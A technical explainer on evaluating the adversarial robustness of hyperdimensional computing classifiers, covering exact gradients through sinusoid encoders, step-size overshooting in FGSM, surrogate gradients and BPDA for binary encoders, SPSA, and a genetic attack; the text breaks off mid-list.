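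Automatic differentiation does all this without extra code. Torchhd, a Python library for hyperdimensional computing, treats B as untrainable by default, so the software doesn't compute a gradient for B. The evaluator only has to request the gradient for the input, because it still passes through B.

### Why this is not decoding

Barkam and colleagues describe this stage as retrieving "an adversarial hypervector from the loss function" and then returning to the original space through the activation function and the encoding matrix. That sounds like decoding, or finding the image that a given hypervector encodes. Decoding would require inverting both φ and B, but φ is a cosine, which takes the same value at infinitely many points, and B has no inverse because it has 10,000 rows and 784 columns.

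The backward pass uses the transpose Bᵀ, so it needs neither an inverse of B nor an image whose encoding is g. The vector g is a list of rates, and usually no such image exists. Every matrix has a transpose, and the formula holds even if B has repeated rows or fewer rows than the image has pixels. When B has fewer rows than the image has pixels, some changes to the image leave Bx unchanged. The gradient correctly has no component along those changes, because they don't affect the scores.

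The transpose of a large random matrix roughly undoes it, which may be one reason for the confusion, although the attack does not use this property. If the entries of B are independent standard normal numbers, BᵀB is close to D times the identity matrix, where D is the number of rows. With D = 10,000, dividing Bᵀ(Bx) by D therefore recovers a 784-pixel image x with an error of about 28% of its norm.

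The transpose also removes the parts of g that the attacker cannot use. The encodings of all possible images form a surface with at most 784 dimensions in a 10,000-dimensional space, so small changes to the image cannot move h in most directions. The two multiplications remove any part of g that is perpendicular to the surface at h.

### Four activation functions

*Domain-Aware Hyperdimensional Computing for Edge Smart Manufacturing* (Jalil Piran, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses the same general form for the encoder and compares two choices of φ, the identity and the cosine. The table adds tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and the product of a cosine and a sine that Barkam and colleagues attacked.

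| Activation φ(z) | Slope φ′(z) | How the slope behaves |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | The same everywhere |
| tanh z | 1 − tanh² z | Always positive, below 0.01 once z is beyond about ±3 |
| cos(z + b) | −sin(z + b) | Swings between −1 and 1 with period 2π |
| cos(z + b) · sin z | cos(2z + b) | Swings between −1 and 1 with period π |

With the identity activation, the gradient is Bᵀg. The inner product of a class hypervector C with Bx equals the inner product of BᵀC with x, so each class reduces to a template of 784 numbers and the high-dimensional space offers no protection. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) states that, after normalisation, a linear random encoder approximates the cosine similarity of the raw inputs.

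An evaluator can compute the robust accuracy of such a model exactly. Let u be the difference between the normalised hypervectors of a rival class and the true class. The rival wins when u·Bx is positive. This quantity is linear in x, so one infinity-norm sign step raises it as far as the budget allows, as with logistic regression. The step is still optimal after pixels are clipped to their legal range, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the best direction. For a ten-class model, nine such steps for each image, one per rival, determine whether any attack within the budget can succeed. The case is realistic, since Jalil Piran and colleagues got more than 91% accuracy on images of metal 3D printing from a linear encoder with 2,000 coordinates.

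The slope of tanh never changes sign, so the problem with tanh is saturation. When the entries of B are standard normal, each coordinate of z has a standard deviation equal to the Euclidean length of the image, which is around 9 for an MNIST digit with pixels between 0 and 1. About three quarters of the slopes are then below 0.01. Nearly a third of the coordinates lie beyond ±9, where single precision rounds tanh to ±1 and the computed slope is exactly zero. The remaining coordinates still provide a usable direction. Shrinking the rows of B would remove the problem, but an evaluator is not allowed to change the model.

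The periodic functions never saturate, because about the same number of slopes are steep however large z becomes. Their problem is that each slope changes sign at regular intervals, so it is reliable only near the current input.

### The product of a cosine and a sine

Barkam and colleagues use the sinusoid encoder, whose coordinates are

hᵢ = cos(Bᵢ·x + bᵢ) · sin(Bᵢ·x)

where Bᵢ is row i of B. *HDMark* (2026), a method for watermarking hyperdimensional models, describes the same encoder. It looks awkward to differentiate, with two oscillating factors and a phase in only one of them, but a standard identity simplifies it. For any u and v, sin u · cos v = ½[sin(u + v) + sin(u − v)]. Setting u = z and v = z + b gives

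cos(z + b) · sin z = ½[ sin(2z + b) − sin b ]

The second term doesn't depend on the input, so the derivative is cos(2z + b). The product rule confirms it: the derivative is cos(z + b)·cos z − sin(z + b)·sin z, which is the formula for the cosine of the sum of the two angles. The whole backward pass is

∇ₓL = Bᵀ( cos(2Bx + b) ⊙ g )

This is the exact gradient of the model, with no surrogate derivatives. Barkam and colleagues cite the success of their attacks as evidence that back-propagation through their model can be accurate. The algebra is better evidence because it holds whether or not the attacks succeed.

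The identity also shows that each coordinate of the encoder is a single sine wave, at twice the frequency set by B, plus a constant fixed when the model was built. Sines and cosines with uniformly random phases have the same distribution, so the encoder is the ordinary cosine encoder with B doubled and the output halved, apart from the added constants.

### The kernel that the encoder approximates

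Barkam and colleagues say that their hypervectors "precisely approximate" the Gaussian kernel through inner products. The idea comes from Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, which introduced random features whose inner products approximate a chosen shift-invariant kernel, one that depends only on the difference between two inputs. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) and *Bridging the Gap Between Hyperdimensional Computing and Kernel Methods* (2026) connect hyperdimensional encoders to these features. For the plain feature √2·cos(w·x + b), with w a random row and b uniform between 0 and 2π, *expectation random fourier features* (2015) notes that the average product for two inputs is exactly the kernel. The product encoder has an extra term, −½ sin b, which changes the average.

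To find it, take one random row w and two inputs x and y, and write α = 2w·x and β = 2w·y. The product of their two coordinates is

¼ [sin(α + b) − sin b] · [sin(β + b) − sin b]

Multiply this out and average over b. The term sin(α + b)·sin(β + b) averages to ½cos(α − β). The cross terms average to ½cos α and ½cos β, and sin² b averages to ½. What remains is

⅛ [ 1 + cos(2w·(x − y)) − cos(2w·x) − cos(2w·y) ]

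Now average over w. For a standard normal row, w·v is a normal variable with variance ‖v‖², and the average of cos(2w·v) is exp(−2‖v‖²). The average product per coordinate is therefore

K(x, y) = ⅛ [ 1 + exp(−2‖x − y‖²) − exp(−2‖x‖²) − exp(−2‖y‖²) ]

Only the second term is a Gaussian kernel. When y is zero, all the terms cancel, as they should, because an entirely black image has sin 0 in every coordinate and so encodes to the zero vector.

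The last two terms are negligible for inputs longer than about 2, which leaves a Gaussian kernel plus a constant, ⅛[1 + exp(−2‖x − y‖²)]. Dividing by the lengths of the two hypervectors turns this into a cosine similarity of

½ [ 1 + exp(−2‖x − y‖²) ]

The hypervectors of two unrelated images should then have a cosine near 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, because the term −½ sin b adds the same vector to every encoding. Barkam and colleagues, however, describe the encoder's hypervectors as quasi-orthogonal, which would mean a cosine near 0.

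The constant's derivative is zero, so it doesn't affect the slopes in the backward pass, but it does affect the scores that the attacker differentiates. Suppose the Gaussian part of the similarity averages 0.3 between two images of the same class and 0.2 between images of different classes. Without the constant, two class hypervectors made by adding up many images would have a cosine of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. With the constant, it would be 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92. When class hypervectors are this similar, there is reason to prefer the margin loss to one that only lowers the true class's cosine. Training that corrects the class hypervectors after mistakes removes some of the part they share.

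The derivation assumes a separate random phase for each coordinate. Barkam and colleagues write b without an index, as if all coordinates shared one value, while *HDMark* and Torchhd draw one phase per coordinate. With a single shared phase and long inputs, the constant would be ¼ sin² b, which ranges from 0 to ¼, instead of ⅛. The attacker has the model and can look up b.

Changing the spread of the rows changes the width of the kernel. If the entries of B have standard deviation σ, the Gaussian term becomes exp(−2σ²‖x − y‖²). In the usual form exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²), the length scale ℓ is 1/(2σ). Standard normal rows therefore give ℓ = 0.5, half the length scale they give with a plain cosine, because the frequency is doubled. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Embeddings in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (2020) notes, a wide kernel corresponds to short rows and low-frequency sinusoids. When the rows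 are so short that every z is near zero, h is roughly z·cos b, so the encoder is roughly a linear projection.

*Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* describes an encoder that avoids the constant by storing both the cosine and the sine of each projection, with no random phase. Every encoding then has length 1, and the inner product of two encodings depends only on the difference between their inputs. The backward pass is the same as before, except that each row of B contributes two terms.

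### An example by hand

A model with two inputs and three coordinates is small enough to follow completely. Let the input be x = (0.5, 0.2), let B have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and set b = 0. The class hypervectors are (1, 0, 1) for class 1 and (0, 1, 1) for class 2.

1. The projection Bx is (0.5, 0.2, 0.7).
2. With b = 0, each coordinate of h is ½ sin(2z), so h = (0.421, 0.195, 0.493).
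3. The cosines are 0.955 for class 1 and 0.718 for class 2. The model predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.236.
4. The gradient of the margin with respect to h is (0.828, −1.146, −0.254).
5. The slopes cos(2z) are (0.540, 0.921, 0.170). Multiplying by them gives (0.447, −1.055, −0.043).
6. The first input appears in rows one and three of B, so its derivative is 0.447 − 0.043 = 0.404. The second appears in rows two and three, so its derivative is −1.055 − 0.043 = −1.098.

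The vector in step 4 also shows why the backward pass can't be a decoding. It contains 0.828, but with b = 0 every coordinate of an encoding lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so no input encodes to that vector.

To shrink the margin, the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second by the same amount t. Based on the gradient, the margin should fall by 0.404 + 1.098 = 1.502 per unit of t and reach zero at t = 0.236/1.502 ≈ 0.157. The two inputs still sum to 0.7, so the third coordinate of h doesn't change, and the classes tie when sin(1 − 2t) = sin(0.4 + 2t). This happens at t = 0.15, about 5% below the gradient estimate.

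Longer steps in the same direction do the following:

| Step t | Cosine to class 1 | Cosine to class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.718 | Class 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.816 | Class 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.816 | 0.896 | Class 2 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.804 | Class 2 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.017 | Class 1 |

A step of 0.2 flips the label, and a step of 2 restores it, with a larger margin than the input had at the start. The difference between the two scores is proportional to sin(0.3 − 2t), so the prediction is wrong for t between 0.15 and 1.72, right again until 3.29, and so on. An evaluator who ran FGSM with ε = 2 would count this input as robust, although an adversarial example lies about thirteen times closer. (The example ignores any legal range for the inputs.)

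PGD with steps of 0.04 crosses the boundary at the fourth step. The evaluator should record the success then, because later steps could in principle move the input back across the boundary.

### One long step with 784 pixels

In the toy model, the three coordinates come back into phase together because their frequencies are simply related. Ten thousand coordinates with random frequencies will not, so a real model shouldn't show such a clean reversal. But each coordinate still oscillates, and a long step still carries it past the region where its initial slope predicts how it changes.

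Write θ = 2z + b for the phase of one coordinate, and suppose that the step shifts it by Δ. The exact change in h is

½ [ cos θ · sin Δ − sin θ · (1 − cos Δ) ]

whereas the gradient predicts ½Δ·cos θ. For Δ = 0.56 radians, sin Δ is 0.53, so the useful part is nearly what the gradient promised, and 1 − cos Δ is only 0.15. For Δ = 5.6, sin Δ is −0.63. The gradient predicts a large movement one way, and the useful part is a small movement the other way.

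These two values of Δ are typical of the budgets that Barkam and colleagues used, if the rows of B are standard normal and the pixels run from 0 to 1. For an FGSM step whose signs are unrelated to B, the change in Bᵢ·x is a sum of 784 independent normal variables, each with standard deviation ε, so its standard deviation is √784·ε = 28ε. The encoder doubles that to a phase shift of 56ε. The typical shift is therefore 0.56 radians at their smallest budget, ε = 0.01, and 5.6 radians at their largest, ε = 0.1, which is close to the full period of 6.28.

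FGSM's signs depend on B, since the attacker computes them with Bᵀ, but each of B's 10,000 rows contributes little to any one sign. If the vector that Bᵀ multiplies were independent of B, the part of the shift that helps the attack would be about 0.13 radians in a typical coordinate at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.56 for the incidental part. The helpful parts add up over thousands of coordinates and the incidental parts mostly cancel, but the incidental parts still use up the range in which the slopes are valid.

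For random phases and a normally distributed shift with standard deviation s, the slopes before and after the step have a correlation of exp(−s²/2). This is 0.85 at ε = 0.01 and about 10⁻⁷ at ε = 0.1. At the larger budget, the slopes at the end of the step are therefore almost uncorrelated with those the attacker used to choose it.

The same number is the Gaussian similarity between the original image and the altered one, because the step has length 28ε and the kernel has length scale 0.5. A single step of ε = 0.1 therefore moves the image to a point whose encoding is effectively unrelated to the original's. With finitely many coordinates, the similarities there are mostly sampling noise. *HDMark* gives the standard deviation of the cosine between independent random hypervectors as 1/√D, which is 0.01 for 10,000 coordinates. The label at that point is largely a matter of chance. Overshooting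 can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but it can also change the prediction through noise, with little contribution from the gradient.

Robustness is easiest to overestimate at intermediate shifts, perhaps 1 to 2 radians. In this range the gradient is unreliable, with a correlation between 0.61 and 0.14, but enough of the original similarity may remain for the model to predict the correct label.

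PGD's small steps avoid most of this. Keeping the incidental shift below half a radian requires a step size of at most 0.5/56, or about 0.009, in the unscaled setting. An attack with ε = 0.1 then needs a dozen steps to reach the edge of its budget, and should take more. Trying several step lengths in the same direction improves FGSM with little extra computation, since every shorter step is also within the budget. In the worked example, this would have found the adversarial inputs that the step of 2 missed.

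A random restart drawn uniformly within ε = 0.1 shifts the phases by about 3.2 radians, so the attack begins from an encoding that barely resembles the original. At least one run should therefore start from the unaltered image.

Barkam and colleagues say that the non-linear, non-convex encoding makes gradient-based attacks "relatively unsuccessful", and in the longer paper they attribute their encoder's advantage over two others to its periodic activation function. If that explanation is right, the advantage partly reflects a weakness in the attacks. The gradient is exact, but a one-step attack follows it too far. They used PGD only to generate examples for adversarial training, so their FGSM results cannot show whether the encoder is robust or the attack's step is too long.

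### Input scaling and the length scale

A classifier with standard normal rows and raw pixels would hardly work. Two images of the same digit that differ by 0.5 in 100 of their pixels are a distance of 5 apart. Their Gaussian similarity is exp(−50), about 10⁻²², which is far below the sampling noise. Pairs of MNIST digits are usually at least that far apart, so the model could not recognise a new 3 by its resemblance to the 3s in its training data.

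Practical implementations therefore rescale either the inputs or the rows of the encoding matrix. The documentation of OnlineHD, a hyperdimensional training method with its own software package, describes the same encoder with standard normal rows and notes that this encoder is very sensitive to preprocessing. It recommends scaling each input to unit length, or standardising each feature to a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of features. Torchhd's *Sinusoid* encoder instead draws each row from the unit sphere, which makes the rows about 28 times shorter than standard normal rows for a 784-pixel image.

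The effect on the typical phase shift is large. The table gives the shift for a sign change unrelated to B, along with the kernel's length scale. Both ε and the length scale are measured in raw pixels. The third row assumes an image of original length 9.

| Set-up | Length scale ℓ | Shift at ε = 0.01 | Shift at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, standard normal rows | 0.5 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Raw pixels, entries of B with standard deviation 0.1 | 5 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
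| Unit-length images, standard normal rows | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Raw pixels, unit-length rows | 14 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Each shift is the Euclidean length of the step, 28ε, divided by the length scale ℓ. A model can generalise only if ℓ is not much smaller than the distances between inputs of the same class. For MNIST that suggests an ℓ of several units, in which case one step of ε = 0.1 overshoots only slightly. Overshooting should therefore be mild in a well-scaled MNIST model at the budgets Barkam and colleagues used, and more serious at larger ones. They specify standard normal rows and do not mention rescaling the pixels. Some rescaling probably took place, since their models learned to classify, but the amount is unknown, so overshooting may or may not explain their FGSM results.

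The problem is harder to dismiss for data that need a narrow kernel. Jalil Piran and colleagues tried different standard deviations for the rows of a cosine encoder on two manufacturing tasks. On 3D-printing images with eight classes, accuracy stayed below 23% with a standard deviation of 2 and reached 91% with 0.1. The order was reversed on sensor signals from a drilling machine, with accuracy below 75% at 0.1 and 89% at 2. Each drilling sample has 900 values, from 90 channels at ten time steps. With a standard deviation of 2, changing every value by 0.01 in the encoder's input units shifts a typical phase by 0.6 radians, and changing it by 0.1 shifts it by 6. These shifts are as bad as those in the unscaled MNIST case, even though this model works.

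The attacker must also differentiate any rescaling inside the model. If the model divides each image by its length, the backward pass must multiply by the Jacobian of that division, which removes the component of the gradient along the image and divides the rest by the image's length. Omitting this Jacobian can change the signs that FGSM uses. Standardising each pixel separately doesn't change the signs, but it does change how much each pixel shifts the phases. A pixel near the border that rarely varies gets a large multiplier, so a small change there can shift the phases more than the same change in the middle of a digit.

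Measuring the shift directly is safer than relying on published formulas for these settings. Poursiami and colleagues' formula gives the encoding matrix standard normal entries, but they ran their models with Torchhd's implementations. If those used the library's own sinusoid encoder, the matrix rows were far shorter than the formula implies. To measure the shift, the evaluator can encode an image, apply one attack step, and compute the standard deviation of the change in 2Bx + b, or in Bx + b for a plain cosine. If the standard deviation is well above half a radian, the step is too long.

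## Replacing derivatives that do not exist

The sinusoid encoder is differentiable everywhere, so an attack on it can use the exact derivative. Many other hyperdimensional classifiers use encoders with binary outputs, which take less memory and are faster to compare but have a derivative of zero. The evaluator can either replace the zero with a surrogate derivative or estimate a gradient from the model's outputs. Both methods work because changes as large as an attacker makes do alter a binary encoder's output.

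### Where the zeros come from

Each coordinate of the encoder sign(Bx) changes only when its projection z crosses zero, and a small enough change to x almost never causes a crossing. But if the rows of B are standard normal and x is an MNIST digit of Euclidean length 9, changing every pixel by 0.1 in a pattern unrelated to B flips about 10% of the signs, or about 1,000 of 10,000 coordinates.

Binary record-based encoders have two non-differentiable steps, the lookup in a table of level hypervectors and the majority vote. *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers* (Yang and Ren, 2020) uses a version for MNIST in which every hypervector has 10,000 entries, all +1 or −1, and each of the 256 pixel values is its own level. The hypervector for value 0 is random, and each later one is made by flipping about 20 entries of the previous one, so similar values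 have similar hypervectors and those for 0 and 255 are orthogonal. The majority vote then sets each coordinate of the encoded image to the sign of a sum of 784 terms, one per pixel.

Raising one pixel by one level leaves the final hypervector unchanged more than half the time. Each coordinate's sum has a standard deviation of √784 = 28, so changing one term reverses the vote only about 3% of the time. The one-level increase alters about 20 terms, each in a different coordinate, and therefore flips 0.6 coordinates on average. Raising the pixel from 0 to 255 flips about 140 coordinates.

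Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there are no values between one letter and another, so the attacker's budget is the number of letters they may alter. A common text encoder gives each letter a random hypervector. To represent the trigram "abc", it shifts the hypervector for "a" by two places and that for "b" by one, then multiplies the three together. It then adds the hypervectors for all the trigrams in the text and may take a majority vote.

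### Surrogates for the sign function

The simplest surrogate is the straight-through estimator, which applies the sign function in the forward pass and treats its slope as 1 everywhere in the backward pass. For the encoder sign(Bx), the gradient becomes Bᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoded input. This treats every coordinate as equally likely to change sign, whether its z is 0.01 or 20. In the MNIST example, a step of ε = 0.01 typically shifts z by 0.28, and only about 250 of the 10,000 coordinates are that close to zero, but the estimator gives all of them the same weight.

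A smooth relaxation replaces sign(z) with tanh(κz), where κ sets the sharpness. Its slope is κ(1 − tanh²(κz)), which is largest at zero and falls on both sides. A sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1 gives the same curve with κ halved, since 2/(1 + exp(−κz)) − 1 equals tanh(κz/2). When κ is small, the slope is nearly constant and the surrogate behaves like the straight-through estimator. As κ grows, the curve approaches the sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

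A sharper surrogate curve approximates the step more accurately, but it leaves more coordinates with almost no gradient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off for a surrogate whose derivative has a total area of 1 under it. At a distance v from the threshold, the paper measures vanishing as the area under the derivative between −v and v. This area is near 0 when v falls within the steep part of the curve and near 1 when v lies far outside it.

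### One encoder, three directions

A model with two inputs and three coordinates shows how much the choice can matter. Let x = (0.5, 0.4), and let B have the rows (1, −1), (0, 2) and (3, 0). The projection is z = (0.1, 0.8, 1.5), so the encoded input is h = (1, 1, 1). The true class has the hypervector (1, 1, −1) and its rival has (−1, −1, 1). Their cosines with h are 1/3 and −1/3, so the classifier is correct.

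The attacker wants h₁ or h₂ to become −1. Up to a constant factor, the margin loss is −h₁ − h₂ + h₃, so its gradient with respect to x is

−φ′(z₁)·(1, −1) − φ′(z₂)·(0, 2) + φ′(z₃)·(3, 0)

where φ′ is the surrogate slope. The table shows one FGSM step of ε = 0.1 with each of three surrogates. It leaves out the factor κ, which doesn't affect direction.

| Surrogate | Slopes at z₁, z₂, z₃ | Gradient | Input after the step | New z₁ | Prediction |
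|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 1, 1, 1 | (2, −1) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | Correct |
| tanh, κ = 1 | 0.99, 0.56, 0.18 | (−0.45, −0.13) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 | Correct |
| tanh, κ = 5 | 0.79, 0.001, 0.000001 | (−0.79, 0.78) | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.1 | Wrong |

Only the sharpest surrogate finds the adversarial example, although a step of just over 0.05 would have been enough. The straight-through estimator moves both inputs in the opposite direction. The third row dominates its gradient because lowering h₃ would hurt the attack, but z₃ is 1.5, so a step of 0.1 can't bring it near zero. More steps don't help because the estimator's gradient depends on x only through h, which hasn't changed, so PGD repeats the same move.

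With κ = 1, the gradient points almost opposite to x, with a cosine of −0.92. A step along it mostly dims the image. Brightness doesn't change the sign encoder's output, since sign(B·2x) equals sign(Bx), so most of this step has no effect on the scores.

Greater sharpness is not always better. At κ = 100, even κz₁ is 10, where tanh rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. All three computed slopes are then zero, so the evaluator again has no gradient to use.

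### Choosing the width

The surrogates that work give weight to the coordinates that an attack can actually flip. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, derive a surrogate from finite differences, and the derivation also suggests how wide it should be. Let H be a step from 0 to 1 at v = 0. For a random number r and a scale δ, they estimate its slope at v as

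r · [H(v + δr) − H(v − δr)] / (2δ)

The bracket is nonzero only if the two test points lie on opposite sides of the step. The estimate is therefore |r|/(2δ) when |v| is less than δ|r|, and zero otherwise. The surrogate is the average of this estimate over r. If r is standard normal, the average is a bell curve:

exp(−v²/2δ²) / (δ√(2π))

This is also the exact slope of a step blurred by Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ. For the sign function, which jumps by 2, the slope is twice as large. The straight-through estimator is the limiting case in which the bell curve is so wide that it is almost flat.

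For a sign encoder, the backward pass with the bell curve gives the exact gradient of the cosine score averaged over Gaussian noise in the pixels, provided that δ matches the noise each row produces. The hypervector h always has length √D, where D is its number of coordinates, so its cosine with a class hypervector is a weighted sum of the signs. Averaging this sum over the noise smooths each sign separately. The evaluator should treat |h| as the constant √D, because a standard cosine function would differentiate it even though the real hypervector never changes length.

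A sensible starting value for δ is the shift in z that the attack can cause. With standard normal rows, this is 28ε, or 2.8 at ε = 0.1. For the majority vote in Yang and Ren's encoder, changing every pixel by about 25 levels (ε = 0.1) shifts each sum by about 12, so the surrogate should be about that wide. A surrogate built for one ε may therefore be a poor choice for another. PGD can also start with a wide bell and narrow it as the remaining distance shrinks.

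### Why the forward pass stays exact

An evaluator could instead replace the sign with tanh(κz) in both the forward and backward passes and attack the resulting smooth model. The gradients would be exact for that model, but it is a different classifier. In the worked example with κ = 1, the relaxed encoding is (0.10, 0.66, 0.91) and its inner product with the true class is −0.14. The relaxed model therefore misclassifies the unaltered input, which the real classifier gets right, so an attack on the relaxed model would report success without changing anything.

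The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an attack lowers 1,000 relaxed coordinates from 0.9 to 0.8. If the class hypervector is +1 in all of them, the relaxed inner product falls by 100, which may be enough to change the prediction. In the real model, all 1,000 signs are still +1, so the score does not change. Optimising only the relaxed model does not require any coordinate to cross zero.

Keeping the real sign function in the forward pass avoids both problems. The loss then depends on the real scores, the margin loss uses the real nearest rival class, and the attack stops only when the real prediction changes. The surrogate affects only the direction of the next step.

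Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this into a general method, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For any function f that has no useful derivative, the evaluator finds a differentiable function g with similar outputs, then uses f in the forward pass and the derivative of g in the backward pass. They found that using g in both passes was either ineffective or many times less effective, depending on the defence. Because the gradients are slightly inaccurate, BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with true gradients.

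Inputs crafted against a relaxed model count as failed attacks if they don't fool the real classifier. Such failures show that the relaxation approximated the classifier too loosely, not that the classifier is robust. The evaluator can sharpen the relaxation in stages or switch to BPDA.

### Level tables and stand-ins

BPDA with the identity is the straight-through estimator applied to a whole component. It requires f(x) to be close to x, as when a model rounds pixels to fewer values. Athalye and colleagues used it successfully against a defence that reduced the bit depth of images. The identity also suits the rounding step before a level table, but it cannot replace the table itself, which maps a number to a hypervector.

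The natural stand-in for a table is interpolation. For a pixel value that lies a fraction t of the way from level l to level l + 1, it uses

V(x) = (1 − t)·V_l + t·V_{l+1}

where V_l is the hypervector for level l. The slope is V_{l+1} − V_l per level. In Yang and Ren's table, two neighbouring hypervectors differ in about 20 of their 10,000 entries, so each pixel's derivative rests on 20 numbers. That describes a one-level change well, but an attack with ε = 0.1 can move a pixel by 25 levels and alter some 500 entries. Using a longer chord, (V_{l+k} − V_{l−k})/2k with k near 25, takes all of these into account. At the ends of the range the evaluator uses a one-sided chord, since a black pixel can only become brighter.

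Interpolation assumes that nearby levels have similar hypervectors. If the designer drew every level's hypervector independently, interpolating between two distant levels gives no information about the levels in between. In that case, the evaluator can instead compute the effect of moving each pixel to each level it can reach, without a derivative.

Coarse levels can also provide real robustness that no surrogate should remove. With 16 levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, a black pixel has to rise by 1/30, or 0.033, before it rounds to the next level. An attack on an MNIST digit therefore cannot change any of the black background at ε = 0.03 but can change all of it at ε = 0.04, so robust accuracy may fall suddenly between two similar budgets.

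The closest published test of a stand-in for a level table comes from work on neural networks. Thermometer encoding, a defence, turns a pixel value x into a row of ones and zeros in which entry k is 1 if x exceeds k/l, where l is the number of levels. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Yang and Ren's value hypervectors have the same structure, because each entry that changes does so at one level and stays changed. The attack that the defence's designers built for the discrete encoding left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an infinity-norm budget of 0.031.

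Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards and used this ramp backwards:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at half of it. For a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, it fell from 80% to 30%. The ramp is only a rough approximation of the steps. The published formula gives the encoding as the ramp rounded down, but at x = 0.66 and k = 1 the ramp is 0.56, which must be rounded up to give the correct entry of 1. The ramp's slope is 1 for every threshold the pixel has passed and 0 for the next one above it. The attack worked anyway, so a stand-in can be quite crude as long as its gradient points in a useful direction on average.

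When there is no obvious formula, an evaluator can fit a stand-in for the encoder, for example by training a small smooth network to reproduce its outputs. Training should include altered inputs, since the attack will move away from the original data. Even a stand-in that closely matches the encoder at every training point can have the wrong slope between them. To check, the evaluator can take steps of the size the attack will use and compare the change in loss predicted using the stand-in with the change in the real model's loss. If the two hardly correlate, the stand-in is useless for the attack, even if it reproduces the encoder's outputs well.

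### Letters instead of pixels

A letter lookup becomes differentiable if the evaluator writes each letter as a row of weights, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest, and multiplies this row by the table of letter hypervectors. The output is unchanged, but the loss now has a derivative with respect to every weight. With one backward pass, the evaluator can estimate how every possible substitution at every position would change the loss.

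For a trigram encoder, these estimates are unusually good. Each trigram contains a given position at most once, so the sum of trigrams is linear in that position's weights and the derivative exactly predicts how one substitution changes it. Errors come from the majority vote, from the division by the sum's length if the model uses cosines, and from neighbouring substitutions, which affect each other because they share trigrams.

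An attacker may not need the gradient. A text of 100 characters over 27 symbols has 2,600 single substitutions, each of which changes at most three trigrams. The attacker can try them all on the real classifier, keep the best one and repeat, which takes little computation and requires no surrogate. This greedy search can miss pairs of changes that work only together.

*Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) shows how to optimise many discrete changes at once. The inputs are grids of zeros and ones. The attack stores a real number for each entry and uses a smooth random function, the Gumbel-softmax, to convert it into a probability of flipping that entry. It rounds the result to zeros and ones before running the model, and the straight-through estimator passes the gradient back through the rounding step. The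 same method with 27 choices per position would suit text.

### Estimating the gradient from outputs

Finite differences need no access to the model's internals. The central difference for pixel j is

∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [ L(x + c·eⱼ) − L(x − c·eⱼ) ] / 2c

where eⱼ is 1 at pixel j and 0 elsewhere. For 784 pixels this takes 1,568 queries per gradient, about twice as many as the one-sided version.

The step size c matters more for a binary encoder than for a smooth one. In the sign encoder for MNIST, with c = 1/255, the encodings of the two images in each difference differ in about 3 of 10,000 signs, so the estimate is mostly noise. With c = 0.1, they differ in about 70. Making c as small as rounding error permits, as textbooks advise, would produce estimates of zero.

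Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the pixels together. It draws a vector Δ whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes

ĝ = Δ · [ L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ) ] / 2c

This takes two queries, whatever the number of pixels. If the loss is roughly linear over the step and its true gradient is g, the estimate for pixel j is

gⱼ + Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖ·Δₖ·Δⱼ

The unwanted terms average to zero, but with 784 pixels they are about 28 times as large as a typical gⱼ in a single estimate. Averaging over m draws of Δ divides the noise by √m. If all the derivatives have the same size, 100 draws (200 queries) give the correct sign for about 64% of the pixels, and 784 draws (1,568 queries) for about 84%. With the same 1,568 queries, central differences would get every sign right on a smooth loss. SPSA is worth using when the attacker takes many rough steps instead of a few accurate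 ones. A sign step that is 64% correct gains 28% as much as an exact one, with about an eighth of the queries.

SPSA has another advantage with binary encoders. It moves every pixel, so far more coordinates change. At c = 1/255, the two queries differ in about 80 signs, compared with 3 when only one pixel moves. Both methods fail if the model returns only a label, because the difference between the two outputs is then almost always zero.

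For a sign encoder, a white-box evaluator has little reason to use either gradient estimate as the main attack, because one backward pass with the bell-shaped surrogate gives the gradient of a blurred score, a gradient that SPSA can only approximate. The estimates are more useful as an independent check, or for a component with no obvious surrogate.

### The genetic attack on binary hyperdimensional classifiers

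Yang and Ren used a genetic algorithm instead of these methods. They argued that attacks based on gradient estimation are "generally limited to differentiable objective functions", which hyperdimensional classifiers lack. Their attacker does not know the position, value or class hypervectors but can submit images and see the Hamming distance (the share of coordinates that differ) to each class.

The attack looks for images that reduce the distance to the nearest wrong class, minus the distance to the true class, plus a penalty for changing the image. It proceeds in generations:

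1. Create six copies of the image with random noise.
2. Query the classifier with each and keep the best unchanged.
3. Choose pairs of parents, favouring better ones, and blend their pixels. Only the brighter pixels, in and around the digit, take part.
4. Add random noise to a few of these pixels and repeat until the label changes.
5. Move each altered pixel back to its original value and then towards its adversarial one, stopping as soon as the image fools the classifier again.

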